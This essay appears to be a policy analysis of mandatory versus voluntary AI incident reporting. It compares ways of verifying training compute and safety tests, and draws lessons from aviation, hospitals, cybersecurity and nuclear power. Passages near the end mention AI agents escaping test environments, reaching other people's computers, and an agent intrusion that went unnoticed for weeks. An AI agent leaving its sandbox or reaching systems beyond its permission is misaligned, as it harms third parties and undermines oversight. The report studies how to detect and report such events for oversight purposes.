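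Electricity use is harder to fake because the power supplier also records it. If the data centre used more than three times as much power as the declared run needed, officials could ask the company what the other chips were doing.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute when its developer doesn't publish a figure, as the research organisation Epoch AI does for many models. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can calculate an estimate from those. If it has described the hardware and the length of the training run, they can use those instead. Otherwise they can compare the model's test scores with those of models that have a published compute figure, which is much less precise.

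These estimates don't depend on the developer's cooperation, but they become less accurate as developers publish less. Suppose an outsider estimates that the company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the true figure could be as low as 10²⁶. The company's false figure is only just below that, so the discrepancy justifies further questions but doesn't prove the company lied. Outsiders can say almost nothing about unreleased models, which partly explain why METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's own.

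A cloud provider's billing records are more precise, but a developer could still claim that it spent the rest of its chip time on experiments. An itemised report would make that claim riskier, because officials could ask to see the experiments. European officials would also need help from other governments, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. As an alternative, they propose that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove that they have complied.

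*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes stricter checks, designed mainly for governments that don't trust each other. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. An inspector would repeat samples of the declared work in another data centre that both sides trusted, and compare the results. Once the inspector had verified enough of the register, too little unverified chip time would remain for a secret training run.

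To rule out a hidden training run, an inspector would have to account for nearly all the work the chips do. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of capacity for a year. They do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations. The inspector must account for about 92% of them to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they examine need years of further research. They consider physical inspections possible now, and suggest that more access can often make up for missing technology.

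None of these checks would reveal the failed cyberattack test, which used very little computation. Officials would have to find it in the company's logs or hear about it from someone who knew.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because both have been used before and can test many kinds of claim. Under the AI Act, officials can interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An interviewer could ask several members of the testing team separately which tests they ran and what they found. If the company chose the employees or the topics, as Anthropic partly did when METR interviewed its staff, a failed test might never come up.

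Whistleblowers can report things officials would not have thought to ask about. The AI Office's online tool lets engineers, contractors and other insiders stay anonymous while they send a report, follow its progress and answer further questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If only three people know about a failed test, though, the company may guess who reported it. A separate channel lets companies that build products on another developer's model complain about that developer. These companies are well placed to notice missing technical documents, but they would rarely know about an unpublished test.

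The table shows how each check would perform against three kinds of deception.

| Check | Understated compute | Undeclared training run | Missing safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's own estimates | Catches careless lies | No | No |
| Estimates by outsiders such as Epoch AI | Catches large gaps | Only after release | No |
| Cloud provider's records | Often raises suspicion, seldom proves a lie | Probably, if the developer rented the chips | No |
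| Repeating samples of declared work | Yes, once the methods are ready | Yes, if the inspector can account for nearly all chip time | No |
| Staff interviews | If the right person answers honestly | If the right person answers honestly | If the right person answers honestly |
| Whistleblowers | If someone who knows comes forward | If someone who knows comes forward | If someone who knows comes forward |

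An outside auditor could combine several of these checks, but one that depends on the company for its fees has less reason to challenge what the company reports.

### What a mandate leaves unsolved

Penalties work best against companies that don't report at all, because a regulator can usually identify them. It can compare the reports it has received with a list of companies that have released large models, and write to any that haven't reported. The list will not include companies that train large models in secret or in a country beyond the regulator's reach.

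A regulator can also spot missing items if its form has a separate entry for each one, as the European template does for crawled websites. Staff then have to read the forms and insist on answers. The AI Office gained 38 more staff in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express, but they have to monitor everyone from start-ups to the largest developers.

Besides issuing fines, the office can test models itself and order developers to correct problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam, quoted in the article, expects more orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

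Penalties are much less effective against lies and hidden test results, because officials can punish only what they discover. A legislature could make these easier to prove by requiring developers to submit a signed list of every safety test they ran on a model, including those they abandoned. Under a rule that asks only for "relevant" results, a company that hid a failed cyberattack test could argue that the test was an informal trial. If the company left the test off the required list, a single log entry or email could prove that the list was false.

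## Whether a legal duty makes reports less candid

A developer that must give officials a signed list of its safety tests could shorten the list by running fewer tests. Supporters of voluntary reporting expect legal duties to have this kind of effect, and argue that people will tell a trusted third party what they would hide from a regulator. The AI reporting laws are too new to test this claim, but aviation, medicine, cybersecurity and nuclear power have more experience with reporting, in most cases decades of it.

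### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood air traffic control on the way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2016). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, knew about the near miss but had no way to warn other airlines.

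The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975 and offered pilots immunity for using it. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, relays an account in which the union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information" and the programme received no reports in its first six months. That account may be oversimplified, since the FAA had agreed by August to hand the work to NASA.

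NASA took over on 15 April 1976. FAA's *NASA Reporting* explains that the FAA had realised its power to punish would put people off. NASA had no such power, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. The programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a report within 10 days of an incident.
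2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and stores the rest without it.
4. If the FAA learns from another source that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot's recent record is clean.

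The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA. Reports of accidents or crimes are not protected. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

Reports to the programme rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA had received more than 1.3 million by July 2016. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which examined the programme as a possible model for hospitals, put the programme's budget at about $2 million a year, or less than $70 a report.

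The increase is good evidence that the recipient matters, because the FAA had already offered immunity when it ran the programme itself. But AOPA credits the FAA's deputy administrator with insisting on very strong immunity, so the change of recipient may not explain all of the increase. Immunity also gives pilots a selfish reason to file. For example, a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed can protect their licence by filing a report.

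A later aviation programme suggests that a regulator can receive candid reports if it promises to limit the action it takes against the people who report. In 1997 the FAA began testing Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which airline employees report serious incidents to both their employer and the FAA, identifying the flight and the pilot. A committee of employee representatives, the airline and the FAA then agrees on what to correct. Most large American airlines now have such a programme. Their employees report by name even though the FAA can suspend their licences, because the programme's terms limit what it will do to them.

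Even candid reports give a poor picture of how common a problem is. NASA warns users of its database that the reports are not a representative sample, and that the number of reports on a subject does not show how often it happens. Pilots choose whether to report, and those who want immunity have more reason to.

NASA also can't make anyone act on a report. By 1999 the programme had been warning for 23 years about confusion between flights with similar call signs, and nobody had found a permanent solution. The programme does not recommend solutions, because NASA thinks that taking sides would make the people who report stop trusting it.

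### What hospitals fail to notice

The Institute of Medicine wanted two separate systems for reporting hospital errors. States would require hospitals to report errors that killed or seriously harmed patients, and the public would see the results of the analysis. Hospitals would report near misses and minor harm voluntarily, and the law would keep those reports out of lawsuits. The institute thought hospitals should not ask for confidentiality after serious harm, because the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions.

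It also found that a legal duty did not reliably produce reports. Colorado's mandatory system received 17 reports in its first two years, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. A leading voluntary programme for medication errors had collected only about 3,000 since 1993. Some experts told the committee that all reporting is really voluntary, since people can avoid making even a compulsory report.

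Fear of punishment did not explain all underreporting. Doctors can choose whether to report drug side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, which does not regulate doctors and so can't punish them, yet the committee noted that they were thought to report too few. Manufacturers, which must report, submitted about 90% of the agency's 235,000 yearly reports, although some of these reports relayed what doctors had told the manufacturers.

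The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) later measured how much harm goes unreported. Its reviewers looked for harm in the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured it. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) estimated that the systems had captured 14% of the harmful events. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

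Fear of a regulator can't be the main explanation, because these were internal systems, though fear of a manager or a lawsuit may have contributed. Hospitals reported even fewer harmful events to state systems, 3 of 293, although state rules covered 35. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event* concluded that hospitals were more likely to have missed the events than to have chosen not to report them.

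The inspector general repeated the work with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured at least 94 (35%) of the 266 events they answered questions about. Government rules required them to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). One event that hospitals did not report to the state was a death that reviewers attributed to a five-day delay in surgery.

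Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events, or about 9%, compared with 33% of those they had a duty to report. This difference is weak evidence that a duty increases reporting, because the voluntary figure leaves out reports to confidential patient safety organisations, the sample is small, and the rules tend to cover more serious events, which are harder to overlook.

For several of the missing reports, hospitals said they had misread the criteria or could not tell whether anyone had filed one. The inspector general relied on their survey answers, and a hospital that had deliberately hidden an event would be unlikely to admit it. It is more reassuring that hospitals got better at recording harm between 2008 and 2018, since about half the states had mandatory systems in both years. A legal duty to report therefore did not stop hospitals in general from looking for their mistakes,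 although the inspector general did not compare states with and without a duty.

Congress created patient safety organisations in 2005 to receive confidential reports from hospitals and help them learn from one another. They resemble the intermediary that supporters of voluntary AI reporting want. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* found that they had helped some hospitals but fallen short nationally. Hospitals used different definitions of harm, which made their reports hard to combine, and some were reluctant to share data even confidentially because they were unsure that the legal protections would hold.

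### A protected system that companies left

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over information they voluntarily share, and generally bars regulators from using that information against them. Companies and agencies use a free system called Automated Indicator Sharing to exchange technical signs of attacks, such as attackers' internet addresses.

The system had 304 participants in 2020, 88 in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA, the agency that runs the system, for doing too little to recruit participants.

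The amount of information members shared fluctuated even more, from about 12 million items in 2020 to 0.8 million in 2022 and 10.3 million in 2024. Most of the drop came when one federal agency stopped contributing, and most of the recovery came from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the public collection that year. A frontier AI scheme with six members would be at least as vulnerable to one member leaving.

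Legal protection alone therefore does not keep people in a scheme. The case is weaker evidence about candour, because a company that shares an attacker's address is not admitting a mistake of its own. Admitting a breach is harder, and Congress chose to require companies to report breaches.

In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress tried to combine a duty to report with the protections of a voluntary scheme. Companies in 16 sectors will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Regulators generally may not use a report to punish the company that sent it, and people suing the company may not use it as evidence. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information, and what it obtains that way can lead to enforcement.

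Nobody knows yet whether the combination works, because the duty is not in force. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026 (Hunton, *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

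Part of the delay comes from the number of companies affected. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and many of them objected to the cost and to overlap with other rules. A duty on a handful of frontier developers should be quicker to write, but supporters of mandatory reporting should still allow for the years that can pass between a statute and the first report.

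### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than aviation does, because at most a few dozen companies file reports and everyone in the industry knows who they are. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO also collects accounts of mishaps and circulates the lessons.

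INPO relies little on anonymity. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the embarrassment of a poor grade is one of INPO's main tools. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company that left would lose its insurance. A plant's grade also affects its owner's premiums.

INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Joseph Rees, in his 1994 study of INPO, describes how it confidentially criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The plant's owner changed only after that order. INPO sent its board a severe assessment, and its top executives soon left.

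The Commission has itself acted on the belief that compulsion makes reports less useful. It could have demanded INPO's safety reports but preferred to receive them voluntarily and in confidence. In 1992 a court allowed it to withhold them from a campaign group, in the ruling that gave volunteered information extra protection from public-records requests. Nobody tested whether demanding the reports would have made them worse, so this is evidence only of what an experienced regulator believed. Plant owners must also report specified events to the Commission, usually within 60 days, and it publishes those reports.

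### What carries over to AI

The hospital findings apply most easily to AI companies. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed or doesn't think is reportable, whoever receives the report. OpenAI took weeks to notice its agent's intrusion in Australia, and it did not treat the "wiki incident" as a security breach. The inspector general's main remedy for hospitals was a list of events that staff should report, and a similar list for AI companies would work whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary.

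NASA protects pilots by removing their names from reports, which would work poorly for AI developers. NASA can remove a name from one of 30,000 reports and leave a useful account of what happened, but with only half a dozen frontier developers, removing the name would do little to hide who reported. An AI scheme would have to accept that the recipient knows who is reporting and limit what the recipient may do with the report, as INPO and the airlines' own programmes do.

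An AI company is also a different kind of reporter from a pilot. A pilot usually reports a slip made in seconds and shares the danger with the passengers. A company reports after its lawyers have read the draft, and the event may result from a decision it made to save time or money. Immunity for inadvertent mistakes makes sense for a pilot who misheard an instruction, but less sense for a company that cut its safety testing from six weeks to one, because the fear of penalties helps deter such cuts.

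Individual engineers are more like pilots. A body like NASA could take reports directly from them and protect them from both their employers and the state. But a company with a small testing team could often guess who had written a report, as with whistleblowers.

In 1979 most of INPO's members were local monopolies that hardly competed, and all of them expected to suffer if one had another accident. AI developers may also all be blamed for one developer's disaster, but they compete for the same customers and staff, so each has more to lose from telling the others about a weakness. Frontier developers also don't yet have an insurer they can't operate without.

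### Dividing the information between two regimes

Aviation, nuclear power and the Institute of Medicine's plan for hospitals all divide reporting in roughly the same way. The law requires reports of serious harm, and a separate channel accepts protected reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum favours a similar split for AI. Kolt and colleagues also want reports of near misses, and note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only harm that has already happened.

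In its simplest form, the design for AI would also put plain numbers such as training compute on the compulsory side.

| | Compulsory report | Protected voluntary report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Countable facts and serious harm | Near misses and early warnings |
| Recipient | A regulator | A separate body that cannot punish |
| Penalty for silence | Yes | None |
| Use against the developer | The regulator may investigate and act | None, though a regulator may act on evidence from elsewhere |
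| Exceptions to the protection | | Serious harm, deliberate violations and late reports |
| What others learn | Totals, and the main facts of serious incidents | Warnings without the details that would help an attacker |

The separate body can be a government agency. The FAA pays for NASA's programme, and both are federal agencies. The nearest American equivalent for AI may be the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has technical staff and can't fine developers.

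Compulsory reporting works well for training compute. The company in the running example knows that it used 3 × 10²⁶ operations because it had to plan and pay for them, so a duty to report the figure would not give it a reason to avoid finding out. The report doesn't depend on a nervous employee speaking frankly, and officials can check the number against outside records. Companies may still shift work into categories that the definition leaves out, but a promise of immunity would not prevent that.

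A failed dangerous-capability test is harder to classify. If a company's model gives working help with a cyberattack during a test, nobody is hurt, so a simple design that requires reports only of actual harm treats the result as an early warning and lets the company keep it secret. But if the law requires companies to report such results, they may not look for the weakness in the first place.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company thinks an extra test has a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness. Finding it before release benefits the company by 6, and reporting it harms the company by 10 through delay, bad publicity and legal risk. If the company must report, the test's expected value is 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, so the company does not run it. If reporting is voluntary, the expected value is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the company runs the test, fixes what it can and does not report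 any weakness it finds.

Now suppose that legal protection reduces what the company loses by reporting from 10 to 4. Under a duty, the test is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1, so the company both tests and reports. Under a voluntary scheme, it would still not report, because it would lose 4 and gain nothing. Pilots do gain from reporting, since a report can save them from a suspension, but a developer that has broken no rule has no penalty to avoid.

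A better rule than the simple design would require developers to run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests and report every result, as European law partly does. For weaknesses that testers find by improvising, such as the rephrased request, the law could require a report but bar its use in fines and lawsuits, as the 2022 cybersecurity act does for breaches. The company would face a penalty only for hiding the result. This works only if the protection reduces what a company stands to lose by reporting, and no statute can protect it from the reaction of customers who read about the failure in a leaked report.

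An agent that left its test environment without causing damage is the AI equivalent of the United crew's near miss. The useful part of the report is how the agent got out, which investigators can't reconstruct from a date and a category. An engineer who writes freely might also admit that someone had ignored an alert, so the report belongs in the protected channel. The recipient should pass the lesson on quickly, because other developers may use the same test software, and TWA's crash came only six weeks after United's near miss.

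But "without causing damage" is often the company's first guess. If the agent reached someone else's computer, the owner may be the only one who can tell whether anything is missing. The design needs to require developers to notify the owner within a few days, even when they believe the agent did no harm. It could also require them to tell the regulator how many times agents left their test environments each quarter, and to answer yes or no on whether the agents reached anyone else's systems.

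Under this split, the developer gives the regulator the bare facts and explains them to the protected body. If it later discovers that the agent did serious damage, it would also have to file a compulsory report, just as NASA's protection does not cover aviation accidents. Companies would still have to recognise the event when it happened, so the list of reportable events should explicitly include escapes by an agent that was only trying to finish its task. Otherwise, staff could dismiss them as ordinary software faults.
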